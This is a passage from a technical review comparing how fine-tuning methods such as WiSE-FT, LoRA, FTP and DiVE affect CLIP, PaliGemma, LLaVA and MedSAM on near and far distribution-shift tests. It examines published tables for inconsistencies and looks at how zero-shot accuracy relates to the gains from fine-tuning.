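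Scores on different test sets are not directly comparable, since choosing among ImageNet-R's 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. Kim and colleagues report that one zero-shot CLIP model scores 77.6 per cent on ImageNet-R and 68.3 per cent on ImageNet. It makes more sense to compare methods on the same set.

### A small near loss for a large far gain

Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with most of the methods described earlier. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last row, they averaged the SPD model's weights with the pretrained weights.

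| Model | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | A | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.68 | 61.41 | 56.77 | 30.60 | 45.53 |
| Linear probing | 78.25 | 67.68 | 52.57 | 26.54 | 48.26 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 83.66 | 73.82 | 43.06 | 21.40 | 45.52 |
| L2-SP | 83.44 | 73.20 | 43.89 | 20.55 | 46.60 |
| FTP | 84.19 | 74.64 | 47.23 | 26.50 | 50.23 |
| SPD | 84.21 | 74.83 | 49.09 | 25.42 | 51.18 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.94 | 72.47 | 63.33 | 33.18 | 54.20 |
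| SPD with averaging | 81.70 | 73.29 | 63.69 | 34.37 | 54.55 |

Vanilla fine-tuning raised accuracy by 12.4 points on V2 and lowered it by 13.7 on R. WiSE-FT scored 1.4 points lower than vanilla fine-tuning on V2 but 20.3 points higher on R, where it also beat the zero-shot model. Averaging had a similar effect on the SPD model, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points on V2 and raising it by 14.6 on R.

ImageNet-V2 behaves almost like a second in-distribution test. Across the nine fine-tuned models that Tian, Huang and Kira compared, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and −0.57 with accuracy on ImageNet-R. On the VQA benchmark, in-distribution accuracy likewise correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on near sets but only weakly with accuracy on far sets.

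The vanilla row contains an error, because its four OOD scores average 45.95 per cent but the paper prints 46.98. If one score is a misprint, its true value is about four points higher. Even if the misprint is the R score, WiSE-FT gained about 16 points on R.

The zero-shot scores on R and A, the two sets in the table with only 200 classes, are also about 20 points lower than in other papers, while the scores on ImageNet and V2 are within a point. Tian, Huang and Kira may have let the model choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which would lower every method's score on R and A. That could change the size of the far gain but not the loss on V2.

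### The near loss disappears in some other experiments

Chopra and colleagues found such a loss with the CLIP model ViT-B/32 but not with ViT-B/16, which Tian, Huang and Kira probably used. With ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT was more accurate than vanilla fine-tuning on both V2 (73.1 per cent against 70.6) and R (75.1 against 65.6). The next table gives the accuracy of WiSE-FT minus that of vanilla fine-tuning in four studies. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are image networks of similar size, but ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches and is more accurate. ViT-L/14 is larger than both.

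| Study | CLIP model | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian, Huang and Kira | ViT-Base | −2.7 | −1.4 | +20.3 |
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | −4.7 | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| Chopra and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | +0.7 | +1.9 | +13.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +2.4 | +14.7 |
| Wortsman and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +9.6 |

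The six rows do not come from six independent experiments. Kim and colleagues list exactly the same ViT-L/14 scores for WiSE-FT as Wortsman and colleagues, so their figures for the smaller models may come from the same source.

WiSE-FT lowered V2 accuracy only where it also lowered ImageNet accuracy. In every row, the change on V2 was one to about two points better than the change on ImageNet. The loss on V2 therefore mostly reflects the loss in ID accuracy. If WiSE-FT does not lower ID accuracy, these results give no reason to expect a loss on near data.

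Tian, Huang and Kira's result differs from the ViT-B/16 result of Chopra and colleagues mainly because vanilla fine-tuning scored higher on V2 in the first study, at 73.8 per cent against 70.6. That accounts for 3.2 of the 3.9 points between the two changes. WiSE-FT scored much the same in both studies, at 72.5 and 73.1 per cent. Tian, Huang and Kira's baseline was already stronger on near data, so averaging had less room to improve on it.

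Their training recipe may explain the stronger baseline. They trained for 30 passes through ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, which often improves ID accuracy. It included Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. But Wortsman and colleagues repeated some of their CLIP experiments with stronger augmentation and found similar trends, so augmentation alone may not be enough to remove the benefit of averaging.

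The type of model does not explain the difference, because WiSE-FT with ViT-B/32 lost 2.7 points on V2 in one study and gained 1.9 in another. The ViT-B/32 result of Chopra and colleagues looks doubtful, because WiSE-FT and vanilla fine-tuning have the same score on ImageNet-Sketch, 43.34 per cent, which may be a copying error.

Another possible cause is the averaging weight α. Neither Tian, Huang and Kira nor Chopra and colleagues report the value they used for WiSE-FT on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues give results for a range of values with ViT-L/14:

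| α | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 89.9 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 90.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 |
| 1 (vanilla fine-tuning) | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 |

Reducing α from 1 to 0.5 improves accuracy on all three sets. Reducing it further to 0.2 raises accuracy by another 0.9 points on R but lowers it by 3.0 points on V2. Whether the method shows a trade-off therefore depends on which two values of α a researcher compares. In Tian, Huang and Kira's experiment, a value closer to 1 might have kept much of the gain on far data without the loss on near data, but they do not report a sweep that would settle this.

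### Other methods on near and far images

The ranking of SPD and FTP reversed between the near and far sets in the main VQA experiment, but it does not on ImageNet. SPD leads by 0.2 points on V2, 1.9 on R and 1.0 on Sketch, while FTP leads by 1.1 on A. FTP also fits the fine-tuning data as well as SPD does on ImageNet, whereas it was more than five points behind on ID data in the VQA experiment. Both methods beat vanilla fine-tuning on every set in the table.

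Kim and colleagues, who used ViT-B/32, report a clearer trade-off between two other methods. Uniform Soup averages the weights of many fine-tuned models, apparently 72, judging by the number of trained parameters. R-Adapter, their own method, freezes the pretrained model, trains small added layers and then scales down their effect, much as WiSE-FT does.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
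| Vanilla fine-tuning | 75.9 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 20.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 76.6 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 31.9 |
| Uniform Soup | 80.0 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 29.2 |
| R-Adapter | 77.7 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 35.6 |

Uniform Soup is best on V2 but trails R-Adapter by 4.2 points on R and 6.4 on A. It combines only fine-tuned models, while WiSE-FT and R-Adapter keep a large share of the pretrained model. All three beat vanilla fine-tuning on every set, so the trade-off appears only between one robust method and another.

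Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on a near test and lower it on a far one even when the pretrained weights stay fixed. Kim and colleagues also compared methods trained on only 16 images per class. One of these, CoOp, learns vectors that replace part of each class's caption. It raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on V2 from 61.9 to 64.2 per cent but lowered it on R from 77.6 to 75.2 per cent. R-Adapter raised both, to 67.0 per cent on V2 and 79.1 per cent on R.

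Tian, Huang and Kira also tested segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to each object. They fine-tuned a model on Pascal-Context, a dataset of everyday scenes, and tested it on copies of the test images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. These copies count as near because they are made from the original test images, although strong noise can make them very hard to read. SPD beat FTP by 0.5 points on the clean images and also led on all four kinds of altered image, by as much as 3.9 points on noise.

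### MedSAM on skin and breast images

In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) labelled their test sets as close or far before comparing methods, so their results need less interpretation than those on ImageNet. They studied MedSAM, a segmentation model trained on more than a million medical images. The user draws a box around a region, and MedSAM outlines the structure inside it.

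MedSAM was fine-tuned on ISIC 2018, a set of 2,594 close-up images of skin lesions, with a tenth held back for validation and another tenth for testing. The near set, PH2, has 200 skin images from another source. The two far sets are BUSI, with 647 breast ultrasound images, and CBIS-DDSM, with 362 mammograms. Both differ from the fine-tuning data in the type of image and the structure to outline.

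The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted region P overlaps the region T that experts marked:

Dice = 2 × |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|).

The vertical bars give the number of pixels in a region. If the model marks 100 pixels, the experts mark 120, and 88 are in both regions, the Dice score is (2 × 88)/(100 + 120) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

Haralovic and colleagues trained each of six methods for five passes through the data, with three random seeds. MedSAM's encoder turns the image into features, and its decoder turns those features and the box into an outline. Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds trainable vectors either to the encoder's input (shallow) or to the input of every block (deep). The table gives the average gain in Dice over the zero-shot model.

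| Method | Parts it trains | ID | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | LoRA matrices in encoder and decoder | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| Full fine-tuning | Encoder and decoder | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| Shallow VPT | Added vectors and decoder | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| Deep VPT | Added vectors and decoder | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Decoder only | Decoder | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
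| Encoder-only LoRA | LoRA matrices in encoder | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |

Standard LoRA gains the most on ID and near images and loses the most on far ones, where its drop of 0.176 is nearly seven times its near gain. Full fine-tuning ranks second on near images and first among the fine-tuning methods on far ones, though it still does slightly worse there than MedSAM without fine-tuning.

Chance variation between runs cannot explain the result for standard LoRA, whose scores over the three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.001 on near images and 0.017 on far ones. But the order of the four lowest methods on near images means little, because their scores are within 0.004 of one another.

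Haralovic and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for the other methods, so the result does not show that training all the weights is safer than LoRA in general. A difference of that size strongly affected CLIP's accuracy on shifted images. Full fine-tuning also used smaller batches and so took four times as many steps, which offsets part of the difference. A run of standard LoRA at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of its settings.

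The two LoRA variants make a better comparison because they share a learning rate. Restricting LoRA to the encoder reduced the loss on far images from 0.176 to 0.043 but removed the average gain on ID and near images. Haralovic and colleagues connect this to changes in the decoder's internal representations.

### Inaccurate boxes and the far scores

The study also varied how accurate the boxes were, since a doctor's box may be too large or badly placed. During training, the boxes were exact, off by a fixed 20 pixels, or off by a random amount between 0 and 100 pixels. In testing, the error ranged from 0 to 200 pixels on images 1,024 pixels wide. The gains in the table are averages over the three kinds of training and, apparently, over all the box errors used in testing.

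In all six methods, training on boxes with random errors instead of exact boxes raised the near score by 0.018 to 0.042 and lowered the far score by 0.015 to 0.103. With standard LoRA, for example, the near gain over zero-shot grew from 0.015 to 0.042, while the far loss grew from 0.142 to 0.228. Each comparison used the same fine-tuning method and skin images, so these results are stronger evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between two unrelated methods.

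The model may have learned to correct a loose box by relying on features of skin lesions. Those features would help with another set of skin images but could cause errors on an ultrasound scan. Haralovic and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Box errors also make the far scores harder to interpret. An error of 200 pixels increased the area of the box by 280 per cent on average, but by as much as 1,328 per cent for small lesions in mammograms. Haralovic and colleagues report that the zero-shot model beat every adapted model on the breast images at the higher levels of error, which suggests that some adapted models did as well as it did when the boxes were accurate. Part of the drop in far scores may therefore come from inaccurate boxes rather than the unfamiliar type of image.

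The paper's abstract is more favourable to fine-tuning than these results are. According to the abstract, adaptation improves performance on ID and near data and "often reduces" it on far data. Averaged over the three kinds of training, only standard LoRA and full fine-tuning improved performance on ID and near data. On far data, all six methods did worse than the zero-shot model under all three kinds of training.

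The abstract also recommends training with random box errors because they produce "more robust and better performing models". This holds for ID and near images, but every method scored worst on far images when trained this way. Full fine-tuning with random box errors had the best overall result, an average gain of only 0.013 when ID, near and far data count equally, including a loss of 0.029 on far data. On this evidence, a hospital that needs one model for both skin and breast images would have gained little from fine-tuning.

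### Shifted images of known classes and unseen classes

A model fine-tuned on ImageNet can be tested on new kinds of images of classes it knows, such as a sketch of a dog, or on classes that ImageNet does not list, such as a specific aircraft model. CLIP can still attempt the unlisted classes if the user supplies captions for them. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for the two tests. The paper uses "zero-shot performance" for results on unlisted classes, even after fine-tuning. "Unseen-class accuracy" is clearer, since "zero-shot accuracy" otherwise means accuracy before fine-tuning.

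The DiVE method uses CLIP's own pretraining loss and tries to keep the relative positions of image and text vectors unchanged. Two of the comparison methods, ARF and SnD, also use general image-caption pairs during fine-tuning. ARF continues to train on these pairs, and SnD keeps the vectors of their images close to the original values.

The table gives the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 in per cent. "Shifted" is the average over the five ImageNet test sets above, including V2 and R, and "unseen" is the average over ten other datasets, such as flowers, food, cars and satellite images.

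| Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Shifted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 54.9 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| SnD | 82.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 60.7 | 54.4 |
| ARF | 82.7 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 61.3 | 55.6 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

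The six fine-tuning methods rank in the same order on shifted images, unseen classes and R. The order changes on V2, where ARF falls from second place to fourth and FLYP rises from fifth to third. DiVE ranks first on all four measures, so a method can do well on near images, far images and unseen classes at once.

The losses are much larger on unseen classes. Vanilla fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on shifted images and 30.3 points on unseen classes. Part of the loss on unseen classes may come from a mismatch between CLIP's image and text halves. In vanilla fine-tuning, Suzuki and colleagues trained only the image half, with a new last layer, but recognizing an unseen class requires comparing image vectors with caption vectors.

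The loss in accuracy also varied by subject. Vanilla fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about nine points each on Caltech-101, a set of common objects, and on a set of pet breeds, both of which overlap with ImageNet's classes. It lowered accuracy by 55 points on flowers and 54 on cars. The "unseen" datasets therefore differ in how far they are from the fine-tuning data, and an average over the ten datasets depends on which subjects the researcher includes.

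DiVE's lead depends partly on its extra data. With no reference pairs, the method reduces to FLYP and scores 49.5 per cent on unseen classes. Accuracy on those classes rises to 55.2 per cent with 8,000 reference images, 62.2 with 118,000 and 63.7 with the default three million. The comparison with ARF and SnD is fairer than the one with LP-FT, because ARF and SnD both use the same three million pairs as DiVE.

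The two rankings no longer match when the fine-tuning data changes. Suzuki and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on iWildCam (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras) and FMoW (satellite images of buildings and land). The shifted tests use images from different cameras for iWildCam and from different times and places for FMoW. Following common practice, they report accuracy in the worst region for FMoW and, for iWildCam, the F1 score averaged over species, so that rare species count as much as common ones. "FLYP with replay" is their stand-in for ARF.

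| Method | iWildCam: shifted | iWildCam: unseen | FMoW: shifted | FMoW: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 35.0 | 50.2 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| LP-FT | 34.7 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 57.9 |
| FLYP | 35.6 | 51.0 | 41.3 | 45.1 |
| FLYP with replay | 35.8 | 62.3 | 41.2 | 63.0 |
| SnD | 37.0 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 56.6 |
| DiVE | 37.2 | 65.3 | 42.3 | 65.1 |

On FMoW, replay made almost no difference on shifted images (41.2 per cent against 41.3) but added 18 points on unseen classes. Testing only on shifted images would have missed this gain. On iWildCam, LP-FT ranked last on shifted images but beat vanilla fine-tuning and FLYP on unseen classes.

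Chopra and colleagues also test shifted images and unseen classes separately, but their results for unseen classes contradict those of Suzuki and colleagues. When ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned on ImageNet, vanilla fine-tuning raised average accuracy on unseen classes, measured over eight datasets, from 64.9 to 71.5 per cent. It tied with GRACE for the highest accuracy on these classes, but scored lower than WiSE-FT, FLYP, TPGM and SPD on shifted images. WiSE-FT was the best method on shifted images and the worst of these six on unseen classes. With ViT-B/32, however, WiSE-FT scored highest on unseen classes, and vanilla fine-tuning lowered accuracy on them from 59.3 to 57.2 per cent.

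The two studies report very different results on the car dataset. With the same type of CLIP model, vanilla fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy from 59.7 to 68.4 per cent in one study and reduced it from 64.7 to 10.8 per cent in the other, by Suzuki and colleagues. The large drop is easier to believe, because ImageNet does little to train a model to distinguish car models. Suzuki and colleagues also averaged three runs and found smaller losses where the new classes overlapped with ImageNet, as one would expect.

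Chopra and colleagues' text also conflicts with their table. They write that models whose weights moved by more than 30 per cent lost over 15 per cent of their accuracy on unseen classes. They measured a 38 per cent movement in the weights of ViT-B/32 after vanilla fine-tuning, but the loss in their table is only 2.1 points.

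## How zero-shot accuracy bears on the gains from fine-tuning

Vanilla fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R but raised PaliGemma's on all three far VQA sets. The published scores only partly support the common explanation that fine-tuning tends to hurt where zero-shot accuracy is high, because the model has more accuracy to lose and less room to improve, and to help where it is low. Zero-shot accuracy limits how far a score can move, but it is a poor predictor of whether the score will rise or fall, or whether averaging the weights will help.

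### High and low starting points

The link between zero-shot accuracy and the gain from fine-tuning is partly arithmetic, because a model that starts at z per cent can lose at most z points and gain at most 100 − z. CLIP starts at 89.0 per cent on ImageNet-R, so it can gain at most 11 points there. PaliGemma starts at 14.9 per cent on TextVQA and can gain up to 85.1.

Because the gain is accuracy after fine-tuning minus zero-shot accuracy, tests with low zero-shot accuracy would show larger gains even if the two accuracies were unrelated. A negative correlation between zero-shot accuracy and gain is therefore weak evidence that low zero-shot accuracy makes fine-tuning work better.

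The table compares scores before and after vanilla fine-tuning. The CLIP figures come from Wortsman and colleagues and the PaliGemma figures from Huang, Tian and colleagues.

| Model and shifted test | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 95.8 | 66.5 | −29.3 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | +3.4 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
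| CLIP, CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | +2.5 |
| PaliGemma, DomainNet as questions | 33.8 | 59.6 | +25.8 |
| CLIP, FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | +22.2 |
| CLIP, iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | +24.4 |
| PaliGemma, TextVQA | 14.9 | 42.1 | +27.2 |

FMoW and iWildCam belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. As before, the FMoW score is worst-region accuracy and the iWildCam score is average F1, so neither is directly comparable with the other rows. For YTBB-Robust, Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer.

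Accuracy rose on all four tests with a low baseline, as expected from the argument, but on only two of the four with a high baseline, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Both are re-creations of the CIFAR-10 test set, so they are near tests for a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell on ImageNet-R, which is a far test.

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.3 points, from 70.5 per cent, but lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch by 3.0 points, from 60.9 per cent. Accuracy fell on Sketch even though the lower starting point left more room for improvement. The direction of the change seems to depend more on how closely a test resembles the fine-tuning data than on zero-shot accuracy.

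On the VQA benchmark, the datasets with higher zero-shot accuracy tended to gain more from vanilla fine-tuning, not less. The correlation between zero-shot accuracy and gain is +0.50 across VQAv2 and the nine OOD sets, and still +0.27 without VizWiz, which gained only 6 points. The positive correlation is probably due to the variants of VQAv2, which start higher than the far sets and also benefit more from training on VQAv2.

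A low baseline does not guarantee a gain either. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on GQA by training only its last layer, which raised its GQA accuracy from 41.4 to 61.7 per cent. Its average accuracy on TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA was already low, at 20.1 per cent, and fell to 14.4 per cent.

### DomainNet posed as questions

In their DomainNet test, Huang, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on photographs and then asked it what was in images of five other styles. The model answered in free text, so they used a separate text encoder to match each answer to the closest class name. An answer such as "a small dog" could therefore count as "dog".

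| Style | Zero-shot | Vanilla | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ID) | 64.1 | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| Clip art | 57.9 | 82.7 | 73.0 |
| Paintings | 39.8 | 71.2 | 65.1 |
| Sketches | 39.0 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| Infographics | 28.9 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Quick drawings | 3.3 | 18.7 | 17.8 |
| OOD average | 33.8 | 59.6 | 52.9 |

Accuracy rose by 28 points on photographs and by 32 on sketches, although the training data contained no sketches. The model could probably already recognize many of the sketched objects, and learned from fine-tuning which names to use and how specific to be. Fine-tuning may also have improved its recognition of objects in general.

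Quick drawings, which are rough doodles, had by far the lowest baseline but gained only 15 points, the least of any style. No method in the comparison scored above 21 per cent on them.

### When averaging the weights helps

WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on every DomainNet style and on TextVQA, where it scored 37.0 per cent against 42.1. Huang, Tian and colleagues conclude that it works only where zero-shot performance is strong. Tian, Huang and Kira state a weaker requirement, that the model must have some zero-shot ability.

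In FRAMES-VQA, Huang and colleagues name two conditions for WiSE-FT to help, and say that their VQA experiment meets neither:

1. Vanilla fine-tuning must have reduced robustness.
2. Accuracy must stay high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

WILDS is a counterexample to the first condition, if "reduced robustness" means lower accuracy on shifted data. Vanilla fine-tuning raised CLIP's OOD score on iWildCam from 15.5 to 39.9, and weight averaging raised it further to 46.1. On FMoW, fine-tuning raised the score from 23.8 to 46.0, and averaging raised it to 49.5. *AutoFT* (2024), which learns a training objective from a small set of OOD examples, also used weight averaging to reach its record OOD results on both datasets.

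Defining a loss of robustness as ID accuracy rising faster than OOD accuracy doesn't separate the cases where averaging succeeded from those where it failed. On iWildCam, where averaging succeeded, fine-tuning raised the ID score by 37 points and the OOD score by 24. In the VQA experiment, where averaging failed, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32 points on VQAv2 and 18 on the far sets.

Wortsman and colleagues state the second condition as an inequality. With A(θ) for the accuracy of a model with weights θ, it is

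A((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≥ (1 − α)A(θ₀) + αA(θ₁), for every α between 0 and 1.

The second condition is that the averaged model must be at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies. On TextVQA, the two models scored 14.9 and 42.1, so at α = 0.5 the averaged model needed at least 28.5, and it scored 37.0. At this α, the only value with published scores, PaliGemma meets the condition on every one of the ten VQA datasets except VQA-CE. Averaging still did worse than vanilla fine-tuning in the VQA experiment.

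The two conditions can be combined into one. Call the averaged model's lead over the midpoint its bonus. At α = 0.5, simple algebra shows that averaging beats vanilla fine-tuning exactly when

bonus > (fine-tuned accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / 2.

If fine-tuning lowered accuracy, the right-hand side is negative and any bonus is enough, which is the case Huang and colleagues describe. If fine-tuning raised accuracy, averaging can still beat the fine-tuned model, but only if the bonus exceeds half the gain.

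| Test | Half the gain | Bonus | WiSE-FT minus vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet-R | −4.6 | 5.0 | +9.6 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | +1.7 |
| CLIP, FMoW | 11.1 | 14.6 | +3.5 |
| CLIP, iWildCam | 12.2 | 18.4 | +6.2 |
| PaliGemma, DomainNet as questions | 12.9 | 6.2 | −6.7 |
| PaliGemma, TextVQA | 13.6 | 8.5 | −5.1 |

iWildCam and TextVQA make the clearest contrast. They have almost the same baseline (15.5 and 14.9) and similar gains (24.4 and 27.2), but averaging helped on one and hurt on the other. The difference lies in the bonus, so a low baseline alone can't explain why WiSE-FT fails on VQA.

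A low zero-shot baseline usually goes with a large gain from fine-tuning, and the averaged model then needs a larger bonus over the midpoint of the zero-shot and fine-tuned accuracies to beat the fine-tuned model. With LLaVA-7B, zero-shot accuracy on VQAv2 was 3.3 per cent and vanilla fine-tuning reached 72.5 per cent, so the bonus had to exceed half the gain, or 34.6 points. It was 22.6 points, which was larger than any in the table but not enough. On the far sets, the averaged LLaVA model scored 9.1 per cent, below the midpoint of 14.7 per cent.

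The bonus may have been larger for CLIP partly because its zero-shot and fine-tuned models make different mistakes, as Wortsman and colleagues found. The zero-shot model is more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on in-distribution images, so each tends to have more influence where it is more accurate. CLIP also always chooses from a list of classes, so even a weak zero-shot model gives a usable answer. PaliGemma and LLaVA generate their answers as text, and a pretrained model that answers in the wrong form may contribute little to the average.

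The averaging method could also matter for PaliGemma and LLaVA, which were fine-tuned with LoRA. Halving the product BA that LoRA adds to the pretrained weights halves the deviation from those weights, but halving B and A separately leaves only a quarter of it. Huang and colleagues list only one setting, α = 0.5, which could describe either method.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what averaging preserves. It compares how CLIP models arrange images relative to one another, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity to the zero-shot model to 0.40. The averaged model had a similarity of 0.83 to the zero-shot model and 0.59 to the fine-tuned one. If this also holds for other models, averaging preserves much of the zero-shot model's arrangement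 of images, which helps only where that arrangement suits the task.

Methods that keep the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the pretrained model's should depend even more on zero-shot accuracy. The method in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* randomly alters the training images and penalizes the squared difference between the two models' outputs on them. Where the pretrained model is nearly always wrong, as PaliGemma is on quick drawings, such a penalty would pull the fine-tuned model towards wrong answers. The paper's ImageNet experiments don't test this case, because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is already good.

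### Three causes of a low zero-shot score

A low score can mean that the model

- gives its answers in the wrong form,
- lacks a skill that the task requires, or
- saw too little data of the relevant kind in pretraining.

These causes have different consequences for robust fine-tuning. If only the form is wrong, the pretrained model can already solve the task, and a method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values can preserve that ability. If a skill is missing, the weights have to change, and a tight constraint on them may prevent the model from learning it. If the pretraining data lacked quick drawings, the model may have no useful features for them, so there is little to preserve, and fine-tuning on photographs won't supply those features.

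A higher score can also hide a loss of ability. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of the questions but uses the expected form only a tenth of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 6 per cent. If fine-tuning then teaches it the form perfectly but reduces the share it can answer to 50 per cent, its score rises by 44 points, even though it has lost a sixth of the answers it could give before. A robust method that taught the form and prevented this forgetting would score 60 per cent. This may be one reason FTP did so well on the far VQA sets from such a poor baseline.

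LLaVA is the clearest example of a model scoring low because its answers were in the wrong form. It scored only 3.3 per cent on VQAv2, where answers were matched strictly. On the shifted DomainNet images, where the scoring accepted free wording, it averaged 44.3 per cent without fine-tuning. The tasks differ, but a model that can name objects in paintings and sketches should be able to answer more than one in thirty questions about ordinary photographs.

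### What PaliGemma learned in pretraining

In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) describe a base model that users should fine-tune for a task, and they warn that it is not "user (or benchmark) friendly" beforehand. They trained it on a broad set of tasks to give it many skills, so fine-tuning only has to select the right skill and teach the expected form of answer.

Those tasks included captioning images, finding objects, answering computer-generated questions and transcribing all the text in an image. Each task had its own prompt prefix, such as "answer en" for questions with English answers, so a zero-shot score may depend on whether the tester used it. Beyer and colleagues also removed near-duplicates of the benchmark images from the pretraining data.

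PaliGemma had therefore been trained to read text and to answer questions, but not necessarily to answer questions about text. If it responded to a TextVQA question by transcribing every word on a sign, it would get no credit, even if the transcription included the right answer. That would be a problem with the form of its answer, but the model might also be unable to pick out the relevant word.

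PaliGemma's VQAv2 score gives a rough limit on how much of the gain from fine-tuning could come from learning the expected answer form. An answer earns credit only in that form, so PaliGemma must have used it on at least 54 per cent of the VQAv2 questions. If it did so equally often on TextVQA, and if using the right form is independent of having the right answer, it had the right answer to at most 14.9/0.54, or about 27 per cent, of the TextVQA questions. Vanilla fine-tuning reached 42 per cent, so either PaliGemma used the wrong form more often on TextVQA or fine-tuning also improved its ability to answer the questions.

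Beyer and colleagues' results also suggest how far better training could raise each low score. They fine-tuned PaliGemma on each dataset's own training data, using images of the same size as in FRAMES-VQA, and it scored 55.5 per cent on TextVQA, 63.5 on OK-VQA and 73.7 on VizWiz. These scores are only roughly comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures, because Beyer and colleagues trained all the weights and used different data splits.

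On TextVQA, FTP reached 49.1 per cent without any TextVQA training, fairly close to the 55.5 per cent reached with it. On VizWiz, it reached only 25.7 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent after VizWiz training. Poor photographs can't account for most of that gap, since a model trained on VizWiz does well on them. Part of it may come from conventions that training on VQAv2 would not teach, such as how VizWiz expects a model to reply when the photograph doesn't show the answer.

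Image size also limits the TextVQA score. Beyer and colleagues' result rose from 55.5 to 73.2 per cent when they doubled the width and height of the images from 224 to 448 pixels. Some text is probably too small to read at the lower resolution, whichever fine-tuning method is used.

### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest test of form is to change the prompt without changing the weights. A researcher could ask for a one-word answer or put a few solved examples in the prompt. If the score rises sharply, the model already had the ability. For PaliGemma, a failure would be weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because its pretraining tasks used one image at a time and a prompt with several example images would itself be unfamiliar.

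Another test is to train the model on the format of answers alone. One could shuffle the answers in a small set of VQAv2 questions among questions of the same type, so that a question about the colour of a sofa might get the answer from a question about a car. The model would learn to answer such questions with a single colour word, but not how to find the right colour. If TextVQA accuracy then rose from 15 per cent to nearly 42, format would explain most of the gain. Training would have to be brief, since the shuffled answers could also teach the model to ignore the image.

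The closest published experiment is by Beyer and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaliGemma on small samples of each task. With 256 examples, the model came within 20 per cent of its full-data score on most tasks. That is very little data for learning a new skill, so the result suggests that the model already had many of the skills. But the examples included correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned only the form of the answers or quickly learned the skill itself. The scores are also optimistic, because Beyer and colleagues reported the best of several settings and five random seeds.

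To check for missing coverage, a researcher could freeze the pretrained model and train a simple classifier on its features, using labelled quick drawings. High accuracy would show that the features already distinguish the drawings. Low accuracy would suggest that they don't, since the drawings contain enough information to classify most of them. CLIP reached 68.7 per cent accuracy on quick drawings when Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned it on them.

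### Splitting tests by pretraining coverage

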